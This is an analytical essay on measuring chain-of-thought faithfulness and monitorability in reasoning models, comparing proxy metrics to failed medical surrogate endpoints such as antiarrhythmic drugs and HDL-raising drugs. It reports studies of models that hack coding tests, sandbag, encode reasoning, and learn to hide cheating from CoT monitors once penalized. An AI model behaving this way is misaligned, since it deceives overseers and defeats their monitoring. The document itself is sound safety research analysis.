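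Whether a CoT counts as faithful can depend on the definition used. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) describes a model given the clue "7 + 8 * 2". In its CoT, the model claims that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, later adds 7, and answers 23. This is unfaithful under a strict definition, because the CoT hides where the numbers came from, but faithful under a relaxed one, because the CoT includes every step of the calculation. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, collected 21,272 CoTs from cases where the model needed written reasoning to use the clue. Only three plausibly failed the relaxed definition, while models often failed the strict one even on complex clues.

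### Models with planted faults

One way around the problem is to train a model to have a particular fault and see whether a metric detects it. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter model and three kinds of puzzle. They picked puzzles that a similar small model solved less than 20% of the time without a CoT and more than 90% of the time with one. For each puzzle they trained the model on 5,000 examples of each fault:

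- **Post-hoc reasoning:** the prompt gives the correct answer, and the model learns to write reasoning that leads to it.
- **Internalized reasoning:** the CoT is about a different puzzle, such as calendar dates when the question is about binary strings, but the final answer is right. Any real work has to happen inside the model.
- **Encoded reasoning:** a codebook replaces the working vocabulary, so that "island" becomes "reef" and the digit 2 becomes "salmon".

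They tested three metrics, each of which compares the probability of the model's answer before and after a change to the CoT. *Necessity* removes the CoT, *paraphrasability* rewords it, and *substantivity* swaps in reasoning of the same length about another task. If the answer has probability p with the CoT and q without it,

necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

A fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.1 scores 0.91, and no change scores 0. Substantivity uses the same formula. Paraphrasability reverses the sign, so a negative score means the answer depended on the exact wording. When a model is nearly certain, the formula can give a high score even though the CoT made little practical difference. For example, a fall from 0.99 to 0.90 scores 0.83.

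As training went on, each metric separated the model with the fault it was meant to detect from a healthy one: necessity for the post-hoc model, paraphrasability for the encoded model, and substantivity for the internalized model. Some of the signals were weak, though. The encoded model's average paraphrasability was between −0.02 and −0.05, on a scale that runs down to −1, and its scores varied by more than that from one CoT to the next. A developer might detect this fault across many CoTs but would struggle to identify it in a single one.

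Liu, Williams-King and colleagues also set up the tests in a way that favored the metrics. When they measured necessity for the post-hoc model, they removed the CoT but left the correct answer in the prompt. Almost any model would then answer correctly, whatever it had learned. For the internalized model, they measured substantivity with the prompt that had produced its training data and the same sort of filler it was trained on. A model that had learned to reason internally while writing rows of dots might do badly if calendar reasoning replaced the dots, and the metric would then miss the internalized reasoning.

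It is also unclear whether planted faults resemble the ones that arise by themselves. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, had seven models either solve math problems or justify an answer supplied in the prompt. Probes could tell the two kinds of CoT apart in all seven. But when the researchers tested the probes for two of these models on CoTs labeled by human experts, the probes did no better than chance.

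Probes did somewhat better when trained on cases where a hint changed the answer but the CoT never mentioned it. For one Llama model, their average AUROC on wrong answers was 0.62. AUROC is the chance that a test ranks a random unfaithful CoT as more suspicious than a random faithful one, so guessing gives 0.5. The same method failed on a Qwen model until the researchers changed the source of the questions. Telling a model to rationalize is the easiest way to produce an unfaithful CoT on purpose, but it may also be the least realistic.

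### Editing what a model knows

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make pairs of explanations in which one should be more faithful than the other. For example, they edit one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. When asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both copies answer no. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. In most of the experiments, the edit is a false fact placed in the prompt, though a method that changes the weights gave similar patterns.

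A metric's *diagnosticity* is the share of pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score. Guessing would give 0.5. The table covers four tasks on two models, so each metric has eight results. CC-SHAP is the only metric in the table that does not alter the CoT. It checks whether the prompt words that most influenced the answer also influenced the explanation.

| Metric | Lowest | Average | Highest |
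|---|---|---|---|
| Truncate the CoT | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Replace it with filler | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Insert a mistake | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Paraphrase it | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.94 |

No metric significantly beat chance in all eight cases. Paraphrasing was the most consistent, beating it in five. The filler test ranked 82% of the fact-checking pairs correctly on the Qwen model but only 28% on the Gemma model, so a developer who validated it on one model would have been badly wrong about how well it worked on the other.

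These labels are reliable only if the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by measuring whether the faithful explanation was more probable under the model than the unfaithful one. It was in nearly all the fact-checking pairs, but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs. The highest and lowest CC-SHAP scores both come from the analogy task, so we can't learn much from either.

The method also covers only one kind of unfaithfulness, citing a fact the model didn't use. It doesn't test whether a metric detects a missing hint or reasoning hidden behind filler. The researchers wrote most of the explanations themselves because the edited models often failed to mention the edited facts.

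### Expert labels

Another option is human judgment. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), experts read CoTs from four models, marked each one as faithful or unfaithful, and identified the steps at fault. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But the experts couldn't see the model's computation either, so their agreement shows only that they applied the same standard to the text.

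Angdembay and colleagues found that 69% of the CoTs labeled unfaithful had led to wrong answers. Predicting the labels from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.70, which matched or beat every metric they tried except a language model acting as a judge (0.78). This is another example of shared causes, since a metric can agree with the labels because both track whether the answer is correct.

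One standard metric, which removes steps and measures how much the answer's probability changes, scored only 0.35 and tended to rate the faithful CoTs as less faithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can solve it again with a step missing, so removing the step has little effect. If so, the metric measures how much the answer depends on the text, while the experts were judging something else. The result counts against the metric only if the experts' notion of faithfulness is right.

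### Behavior that testers can verify

The remaining substitute gives up on faithfulness and asks whether someone who reads the CoT can detect things that testers can confirm independently. OpenAI's 2025 suite has 13 evaluations of three types:

- **Intervention:** testers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the CoT that the change affected the answer.
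- **Process:** testers use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems, and check whether the monitor can tell which one the model used.
- **Outcome-property:** testers measure a property of the output directly, such as whether the code cheats its tests, and check whether the monitor can predict it.

Most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and easier still when they reasoned for longer. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one's capability while being easier to monitor, but this took more computation. Follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" also helped with monitoring, mainly because of what the model wrote in its new CoT rather than in its reply. Monitorability varied by behavior and was very low on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

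METR ran a similar test with math problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model solved one after receiving a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue. A monitor that saw the problem, the CoT and the output, but not the clue, caught 99.3% of these cases and correctly cleared 96.2% of the cases without a clue. It did about as well on simple clues, which the model often didn't acknowledge in its CoT. But the cases without a clue came from problems the model could sometimes solve, so differences in difficulty may have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

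Scores can mislead even when the behavior is verifiable. During one of OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs, monitorability seemed to drop on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Guan and colleagues later traced the drop to noise. By that point in the run, the model had almost stopped sandbagging, and the evaluation counted ordinary mistakes as cases the monitor should have caught. They now use 60% of the samples to decide whether the intervention affected a problem and the rest to compute the score. With that change, the later part of the run has too few real cases to report a score.

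A high score can mislead too. In one of the studies by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly identified whether a false expert opinion had changed the answer in all 22 cases. But every changed answer matched the expert's and every unchanged answer was correct, so a rule that looked only at the final answer would also have scored 22 out of 22. The test therefore gave no evidence that the CoT was useful. A monitorability score needs to come with the score of a monitor that can't see the CoT.

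### Whether monitorability should be the true outcome

The main argument for treating monitorability as the true outcome is that testers can check it. It is also closer to what most developers want, and Guan and colleagues consider full faithfulness too strict for a safety measure. METR adds that complicated misbehavior, such as planning sabotage, probably requires written reasoning, so it should be visible even in a chain of thought that leaves out simpler things.

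The main argument against using monitorability as a stand-in for faithfulness is that it covers only the behaviors someone thought to test. OpenAI acknowledges that many behaviors remain untested and that models may detect when they are being evaluated. Better-behaved models also produce fewer cases of misbehavior to detect, as happened with sandbagging. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the CoT. In another study by Li and colleagues, a panel of three OpenAI models graded security analyses with access to the reference answers. Its grades were exactly right 42% of the time, while grading every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Human experts with the same information agreed with each other moderately well, so much of the failure came from the monitor.

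Training can also change faithfulness and monitorability by different amounts. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained models to write shorter CoTs. They measured faithfulness by how much a CoT helps a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, but monitors could mostly still detect sycophancy and the effect of biased medical prompts.

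In one case, a model had predicted diabetes almost entirely from patients' glucose levels, and its CoTs gave glucose as the reason. After training, its CoTs still presented raised glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer reliably followed glucose levels, and its faithfulness score fell from 77% to 12%. A monitor looking for sycophancy would have no reason to flag this. However, most of the overall drop in faithfulness scores came from models answering the same question inconsistently, which no CoT could fully explain.

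The better choice depends on what the developer uses the CoT for. Monitorability is the better true outcome for catching a known kind of misbehavior, as long as the developer doesn't extend the result to untested behaviors. It isn't enough for discovering reasons nobody suspected, and neither is any of the other substitutes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that even the existing "ground truths" for faithfulness are tied to particular tasks and may not carry over to others.

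### When the metric and the substitute share a flaw

All of these substitutes make mistakes, and the kind of mistake matters more than the number. In the earlier example of 100 CoTs, training raised the pass rate from 40% to 80% but lowered the number of faithful CoTs from 52 to 44. Suppose the developer checks the metric against one of two substitutes. Substitute A is wrong about a random 20% of CoTs, both before and after training. Substitute B makes no mistakes before training, but afterwards it wrongly accepts 20 of the unfaithful CoTs that now pass the metric, because whatever raised their scores on the metric also leads the substitute to accept them.

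| | Faithful before | Faithful after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 52 | 44 | −8 |
| Substitute A (random errors) | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Substitute B (shared flaw) | 52 | 64 | +12 |

Substitute A underestimates the harm but gets its direction right. Substitute B makes fewer mistakes in total, but it shows faithfulness rising along with the metric, so the developer would conclude that the metric still tracks faithfulness after training. More data would make the estimate from A more precise, but would only make a developer using B more confident in the wrong conclusion.

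It is easy to build flaws like this into a metric by accident. In the editing experiments, a metric that only measured how surprising the model found each explanation would rank nearly all the fact-checking pairs correctly, because the researchers used that same measure to confirm their edits. It would also score false explanations highly if they sounded familiar. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* tests whether its grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is too lenient toward its own CoTs by repeating the grading with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results were similar, but that would also happen if both Gemini models shared the same bias.

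The safest substitute is one that the model can't satisfy with the same trick that raises the metric. For example, if a model raises its score on a cue test by adding a stock sentence about hints, that sentence would also satisfy any other test that counts mentions of hints. A coding task with no honest solution is a better check, because the stock sentence doesn't help a monitor tell whether the model cheated.

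## Penalizing the signs of misbehavior: the antiarrhythmic trial and CoT monitors

Penalizing a model whenever a CoT monitor finds a sign of misbehavior is similar to something cardiologists tried in the 1980s. They gave heart patients drugs that removed a warning sign of sudden death, and a large trial then found that the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

### Extra heartbeats as a warning sign

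Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats, often unnoticed, that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. By the mid-1980s, several studies had found that survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die. The cardiologist James Maloney notes in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) that this link did not depend on how well the heart pumped. The extra beats therefore seemed to be more than a by-product of a weak heart.

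Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats very well. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved them for life-threatening rhythms and for milder ones that caused symptoms. Their success against extra beats led doctors to prescribe them more widely. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (2020), estimate that hundreds of thousands of patients a year took them off-label. Maloney describes a large marketing campaign in which advertisements in medical journals played down the drugs' tendency to make some rhythms worse.

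Nobody had shown that suppressing the extra beats kept people alive. Beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, did reduce deaths after a heart attack. But according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, an official description of the trial that followed, it was unclear whether they did so by suppressing arrhythmias.

### What the trial did and found

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in June 1987. It enrolled people who had survived a heart attack six days to two years earlier and who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour that caused few or no symptoms.

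Before randomization, patients tried encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, to see whether one of them suppressed their extra beats, as measured by a portable heart recorder. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), a drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients (75%). Only these patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned each to the drug that had worked or to a matching placebo.

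This design should have favored the drugs. If suppressing extra beats saves lives, the benefit should be clearest in patients whose extra beats a drug has already suppressed.

In April 1989 the trial's safety board found that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final totals, after an average of ten months, as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. They break down as follows:

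| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

The trial continued with moricizine and recruited higher-risk patients. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who didn't take it. The investigators stopped this part early too. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that they also saw little chance that the drug would help in the long run. So the failure wasn't limited to one drug, although all three drugs work in a similar way.

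The drugs don't seem to have caused more heart trouble overall. Further heart attacks, heart failure and nonfatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in the two groups. The review *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* concludes that similar events were more often fatal in patients taking the drugs.

When they published their final analysis in 1991, the investigators didn't know how the drugs caused the extra deaths. The drugs block sodium channels, the pores that let in the electrical charge behind each heartbeat. This prevents many stray beats, but it also slows the signal as it crosses the heart. The usual explanation for the deaths is that where the muscle is scarred or short of blood, a slow signal can loop back and trigger the same tissue again, producing a fast and sometimes fatal rhythm. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*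 likewise attributes the extra deaths to scarring and poor blood supply. If this is right, blocking sodium channels both removed the warning sign and killed patients.

### Which condition failed

The causal diagram has four parts:

```
          damaged heart muscle
            |              |
            v              v
    extra heartbeats --?--> death
            ^              ^
     fewer  |              |  more
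            +---- drug ----+
```

Damaged heart muscle causes both extra beats and deaths, which is enough to explain why untreated patients with more extra beats die more often. The question mark means that the extra beats may or may not also cause deaths. The drug reduces the extra beats, but it can also cause death in a separate way that the heart recorder can't detect.

This separate path violates Prentice's first condition. If few extra beats had meant the same lower risk with and without the drug, suppressing them would have reduced deaths. The death rate rose, so patients who had few extra beats because of the drug must have been in more danger than patients who had few without it.

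CAST also came close to observing a principal stratum, which researchers normally can't do. Before randomization, every patient had shown frequent extra beats without a drug and few with one. This only roughly identifies the patients whose surrogate improved because of the drug, since the number of extra beats varies from day to day and some patients would have improved anyway. But the true outcome got much worse in this group, so the one-sided version of causal sufficiency, which requires the true outcome to improve wherever the surrogate improves enough, also failed.

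The trial can't show whether extra beats are dangerous or only a harmless sign of damage. If they are harmless, suppressing them did no good, but if they are dangerous, suppressing them may have saved some patients while the drugs' other effects killed more. Either way, the suppression of extra beats was a misleading surrogate for these drugs' effect on survival.

### What the trial predicts about training

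In the diagram for a CoT monitor, a model's tendency to hack replaces the damaged muscle, signs of hacking in the CoT replace the extra beats, hacks replace deaths, and a penalty for CoTs that the monitor flags replaces the drug. The developer hopes the penalty will weaken the tendency to hack. But the penalty acts on the signs, and a model can stop showing them without hacking any less.

A monitor that detects misbehavior well in a model never trained against that monitor should lose this ability once training penalizes what it flags. This should happen when removing the sign of misbehavior is easier than removing the misbehavior itself. Removing the sign will often be easier on a hard coding task, because the honest alternative to a hack is to solve the task.

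Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task passes the tests 5% of the time, while a hack passes 95% of the time. With no penalty, hacking earns 19 times as much reward. Suppose the developer then withholds reward whenever the monitor flags the CoT, and the monitor at first misses 2% of hacks. A hack now earns reward 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9% of the time. If the monitor never flags honest work, an honest attempt still earns reward 5% of the time, so training favors honest attempts.

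But training also reinforces the few hacks the monitor misses, because only those earn reward. As they become more common among hacks, the monitor's miss rate rises. Once it passes about 5.3%, hacking again earns more reward on average than honest work. If honest attempts passed 60% of the time, the miss rate would have to exceed about 63% before that happened.

These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a penalty could work well early in training and badly later, and that the change could come sooner on harder tasks. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues argue in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that when a monitor misses some bad behavior, reinforcement learning can increase that behavior if it is easier to learn than good behavior.

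### OpenAI's test of the penalty

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published their results in March 2025. They first measured how well a monitor worked when its verdict was not part of the reward. During a leading reasoning model's training, two hacks had spread to nearly every coding environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests. Both left recognizable text in the code, so the researchers could find them with a simple search and check what the monitor had caught.

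The monitor, GPT-4o, detected 95% of these hacks when given the model's CoT and actions, and 60% when given the actions alone. For the hack that ended the program early, the rates were 93% and 40%.

The researchers tested the penalty in a separate experiment with a less advanced model. Each task gave the model a small codebase with some failing tests and rewarded it for making all the tests pass. The researchers told it not to edit the tests but left it able to do so. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed as submitted but failed a test after they undid the model's changes to the tests. This check doesn't use the CoT, so nothing the model writes there can affect it. It misses other kinds of cheating, such as writing the expected answers directly into the code.

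Rewarded only for passing the tests, the model learned to cheat more and more often. GPT-4o, now reading only the CoT, caught almost all of the cheating from about halfway through training. Its recall rose because the model increasingly wrote in its CoT that it was going to cheat, not because the monitor had changed.

In the second version, the model earned reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor raised no flag. This model wrote honest solutions more often than the first and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it.

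This invented example shows how cheating can fall while undetected cheating rises:

| Out of 100 solutions | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 80 | 50 |
| Cheating that the monitor flags | 78 | 1 |
| Honest solutions that the monitor flags | 2 | 0 |
| All solutions without a flag | 20 | 99 |
| Cheating among solutions without a flag | 2 (10%) | 49 (49%) |

Prentice's first condition fails here because the chance of cheating when there is no flag differs between the columns. A developer who assumed that this chance was still 10% would expect the overall cheating rate to fall from 80% to about 11%. It falls only to 50%, and the number of undetected cases rises from 2 to 49.

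Baker and colleagues also compared the penalty with using the monitor only to filter solutions, which puts no pressure on training. They let the model trained without the penalty try each task up to 32 times and kept the first solution the monitor accepted. Early in training, the penalized model produced more honest solutions than the filtered one without cheating more often. From about a quarter of the way through training, cheating among accepted solutions rose quickly for the penalized model but stayed low for the filtered one.

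By the middle of training, the unpenalized model cheated so often that the monitor frequently rejected all 32 attempts. A developer relying on the filter would then have no solution to use, but would at least know that something was wrong.

A developer who wanted to use the penalty and stop before the change would have trouble finding that point. Baker and colleagues could see it because they had a check on cheating that didn't rely on the CoT. They expect such checks to be unavailable for many tasks as hacks become more complicated and training covers more areas. If the flag rate were the only measurement, the later part of training would look like a success.

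The experiment was limited to simple hacks and a monitor that saw only the CoT. A monitor that also saw the model's actions might have detected the edited tests. Complicated hacks may be harder to carry out without leaving signs in the CoT, although Baker and colleagues expect this to matter less as models improve.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors went too far when they extended CAST's warning against these drugs to kinds of heart disease that the trial had not studied. A similar question arises about how far to apply Baker and colleagues' result, which is strongest for simple coding hacks and a monitor that reads only the CoT. It shows that a penalty can destroy a monitor's usefulness, but not how often this will happen elsewhere.

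### A small training run at Google

Section 3.4.5.2 of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October 2026, provides some evidence from a second developer. The figures here come from *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a forum post that quotes the section. To estimate the effect of training on the CoT, Google analyzed an existing small run that was not part of any production model.

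During that run, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that were silent, meaning the model didn't mention them in its CoT, rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks that the CoT mentioned would fall from about 89 to 80, while silent hacks, which a reader of the CoT would miss, would roughly quadruple from about 11 to 46.

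Google also looked at a comparable run from after it had hidden the model's thoughts, presumably from whatever was grading the model. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which makes it less likely that ordinary training caused the 61% drop. Google takes this as evidence that pressure on the thoughts caused the drop.

However, Cheng quotes no figure for how much hacking rose in the second run, so the 26% increase may have nothing to do with the pressure on the thoughts. In OpenAI's experiment, cheating became more common during training even without a penalty. The quotation also doesn't identify the source of the pressure, which could have been a monitor looking for hacks, as at OpenAI, or a grader that judged the reasoning more generally. Each condition had only one run, so some of the difference could be chance.

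Detection also fell less in Google's run than in OpenAI's. At the end of Google's run, the CoT still mentioned 63.6% of hacks, whereas OpenAI's monitor caught almost none. Weaker pressure or a shorter run could explain the gap. So could the different measures, since Google checked whether the CoT mentioned the hack, while OpenAI checked whether a particular monitor flagged it. Still, detection fell in both cases, and Google hadn't set up its run to test this question.

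### Where the comparison with the drugs breaks down

Encainide and flecainide were directly toxic and killed patients who would have lived on placebo. But a monitor's penalty may only leave in place the behavior it was meant to remove. In OpenAI's experiment, the penalized model cheated less than the unpenalized one. The sign and the behavior both improved, so this wasn't strictly a surrogate paradox, but the behavior improved much less than the sign did.

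The penalty therefore helped a little if the true outcome the developer cares about is less cheating, but it failed almost completely if the goal is to detect the cheating that remains.

CAST had no equivalent of this second kind of harm. The drugs made the heart recordings misleading, but researchers could still count deaths. For many tasks, a developer can count only the hacks that a monitor finds, so a penalty can damage the developer's main way of learning whether the penalty worked.

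Baker and colleagues describe the worst case as a return to the time before reasoning models, when developers had to rely on a model's outputs and internal activations. A developer who keeps trusting the monitor could end up worse off, because clean CoTs would be a reason not to look any further. Developers may also have less monitorability to lose than they did in 2025. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are getting weaker in its pre-release tests.

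A warning sign can be useful even when treatment doesn't target it. Beta blockers helped heart attack patients survive, and Maloney notes that the benefit was apparently unrelated to suppressing extra beats. In OpenAI's large training run, the monitor contributed to the fix for two widespread hacks, though its verdicts were not part of the reward. It detected one hack before any person did and the other at about the same time. The researchers then fixed the bugs that made the hacks possible, and the rate of those hacks soon fell sharply.

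Even this use puts a little pressure on the CoT. If developers fix only the bugs that the monitor finds, training can keep rewarding the hacks that the monitor misses. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility but found no evidence of it in their own runs.

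## Raising the score without raising what it measured: HDL, bone density and trained disclosure

The drugs in CAST removed a warning sign but killed patients through a separate effect. A surrogate can also fail when the treatment does no other harm. It may be only a marker that accompanies good health without causing it, so raising it doesn't improve health. Or it may cause good health in untreated people, but the treatment raises the measurement by producing something that works less well.

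HDL cholesterol is the best-known example of a marker. Bone density in patients who take fluoride is an example of a measurement whose meaning changed. Either problem could affect a metric that rewards a model for admitting that a cue influenced its answer.

### The drugs that raised HDL

Cholesterol travels through the blood in several kinds of particle. People with more cholesterol in LDL particles have more heart attacks, and people with more in HDL particles have fewer. Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012) report in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* that, in observational studies, each standard deviation of extra HDL goes with 38% lower odds of a heart attack.

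A protein called CETP moves cholesterol out of HDL and into other particles, including LDL, so blocking it should raise HDL and lower LDL. Drug developers became interested when researchers found Japanese families whose CETP mutations had this effect, according to *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* (Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein, 2021).

Pfizer tested its CETP blocker, torcetrapib, on 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. Everyone took atorvastatin, which lowers LDL, and about half also took torcetrapib. After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL had risen by 72%, their LDL had fallen by 25%, and their systolic blood pressure had risen by 5.4 mm Hg.

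Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006. MDedge reported 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib with atorvastatin and 51 among those taking atorvastatin alone. In the full analysis, torcetrapib raised the risk of death by 58% and the risk of a major cardiovascular event by 25%. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* puts the absolute increases at 0.4 percentage points for death, or about one extra death for every 250 patients, and 1.2 percentage points for major cardiovascular events.

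This trial alone can't show that HDL is only a marker, because torcetrapib may have failed for the same reason as the drugs in CAST. It raised blood pressure and the hormone aldosterone, and either could have harmed patients while the extra HDL helped them. The review *High-Density Lipoprotein* considers this unlikely. It estimates that if HDL protected people as much as its supporters believed, the rise in HDL should have cut deaths by 75% and the fall in LDL should have cut them by another 25%. The side effects would have had to multiply the risk more than sixfold to cancel both benefits and cause the extra deaths. This is a good argument against a very large benefit from HDL, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

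Other drugs provide a cleaner test. Dalcetrapib, another CETP blocker, didn't raise blood pressure. *Structure-based mechanism and inhibition of cholesteryl ester transfer protein* reports that HDL rose by 31–40% on dalcetrapib and 4–11% on placebo, but the drug didn't reduce heart attacks, strokes and related deaths. A third CETP blocker, evacetrapib, also improved patients' cholesterol. But *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* reports that after about two years, 12.9% of patients on the drug and 12.8% on placebo had had cardiovascular events. Extended-release niacin, a vitamin that raises HDL in a different way, also failed in large trials, according to *CANHEART*.

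One CETP blocker, anacetrapib, did reduce cardiovascular events. In their review, Nurmohamed and colleagues credit the fall in LDL, because a statin that lowered LDL by the same amount would have produced about the same benefit. Some of them work for NewAmsterdam Pharma, which is developing a CETP blocker designed to lower LDL and so stands to gain from this conclusion. Another CETP blocker, evacetrapib, lowered LDL without any benefit, which they suggest was because its trial was too short.

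### What inherited differences showed about HDL

Researchers can also study people born with a gene variant that raises HDL. Chance determines which of a parent's variants a child inherits, so comparing people with and without the variant is a little like running a lifelong randomized trial. If HDL prevents heart attacks, people with the variant should have fewer of them. This method, called Mendelian randomization, assumes that the variant affects heart disease only through HDL.

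A warning came ten years before Pfizer stopped its trial, in *Increased Coronary Heart Disease in Japanese-American Men* (Zhong, Sharp and colleagues, 1996). The study covered 3,469 men in Hawaii, 193 of whom had mutations that reduced their CETP. The more common mutation raised HDL by about 10%, yet 21% of the men with mutations had definite coronary heart disease, compared with 16% of the others.

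Among men with the same HDL and the same other risk factors, those with a mutation had 68% higher odds of disease. If we think of the mutation as a treatment, this violates Prentice's first condition, which requires the same HDL level to carry the same risk with and without treatment. HDL is thought to carry cholesterol from the tissues toward the liver, and CETP helps it unload. Zhong and colleagues suggested that with less CETP, HDL might be high because cholesterol is stuck in it.

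Their evidence was fairly weak, however. The men were in their late seventies on average, so the study missed anyone who had already died, and only about 40 men had both a mutation and definite heart disease. Larger studies later found that variants which reduce CETP activity are associated with less heart disease. This contradicts Zhong and colleagues about CETP, but Nurmohamed and colleagues attribute the effect to lower LDL rather than HDL.

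Voight and colleagues avoided confusing the effects of HDL and LDL by using 14 common genetic variants that affect only HDL. To check the method, they did the same with 13 variants that affect only LDL, which many drug trials had already shown to cause heart attacks.

| Change in the odds of a heart attack per standard deviation | In observational studies | Through inherited variants |
|---|---|---|
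| Higher HDL | −38% | −7% (95% interval: −32% to +26%) |
| Higher LDL | +54% | +113% (95% interval: +69% to +169%) |

The method found a large effect for LDL, but its estimate for HDL was indistinguishable from zero. The interval for HDL narrowly excludes the full 38% reduction but is still consistent with a useful benefit.

They also tested a rarer variant, in the gene *LIPG*, that 2.6% of people carry. It raises HDL without changing LDL, blood pressure or the other risk factors they checked. Based on the observational link, they expected carriers to have 13% lower odds of a heart attack, but carriers' odds were only 1% lower, with a confidence interval from 12% lower to 11% higher.

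This second result hasn't held up well. *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease* repeated the test with 122,733 cases of heart disease, about six times as many, and found 10% lower odds, close to the original prediction. Extra HDL may therefore protect people a little when it comes from this gene, or the gene may protect them in some other way, since it also changes the makeup of HDL particles. Either way, the benefit depends on how HDL goes up, which the surrogate, a blood test of HDL level, doesn't show.

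### Fluoride and bone density

Bone density looks like a safer surrogate than HDL, because mineral helps make bone strong. Sodium fluoride raises bone density a lot. In a four-year trial published in 1990, researchers gave 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis and previous vertebral fractures either 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo. Both groups also took calcium.

Compared with placebo, fluoride raised bone density by 35% in the lower spine and 12% at the top of the thigh bone. Fractures didn't fall:

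| New fractures | Fluoride | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebrae | 163 | 136 |
| Other bones | 72 | 24 |

The difference in vertebral fractures could be chance. The threefold difference in other bones almost certainly wasn't.

Fluoride added mineral mainly to spongy bone, which fills the vertebrae, while the shaft of the forearm, which is mostly hard outer bone, lost 4% of its density. A doctor who scanned only the spine would have missed this loss. The new bone was probably also weaker than ordinary bone of the same density. *Updated consumer risk assessment of fluoride in food and drinking water* concludes that the extra density from fluoride comes with lower mechanical strength.

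Other trials mostly had similar results. Haguenauer, Shea and colleagues (2000), in *Fluoride for treating postmenopausal osteoporosis*, pooled them and found that fluoride made the spine denser without preventing vertebral fractures, and that higher doses caused more fractures elsewhere. But *The Role of Trace Elements and Minerals in Osteoporosis* cites an analysis in which low doses did reduce fractures, so denser bone may still mean fewer fractures when the drug raises density only a little.

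When researchers suspect that a measure is only a marker of health, they need to check whether raising it in other ways improves health, as they did for HDL with niacin and inherited variants. They need a different check when treatment may have changed what a measurement means. If they suspect that treated bone is weaker than it looks on a density scan, they need to load a sample until it breaks, because a better scan would still measure only density.

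### How the same problems could affect admissions

A developer who trains a model to score well on the cue test could run into either problem.

Mentioning a professor's opinion may be a marker of general openness, if models that do so also tend to mention other things that influence them. Training a model to mention professors might then raise that marker without making the model disclose anything else. To find out, the developer needs to test the model on *unfamiliar cues*, which are cues not used in training.

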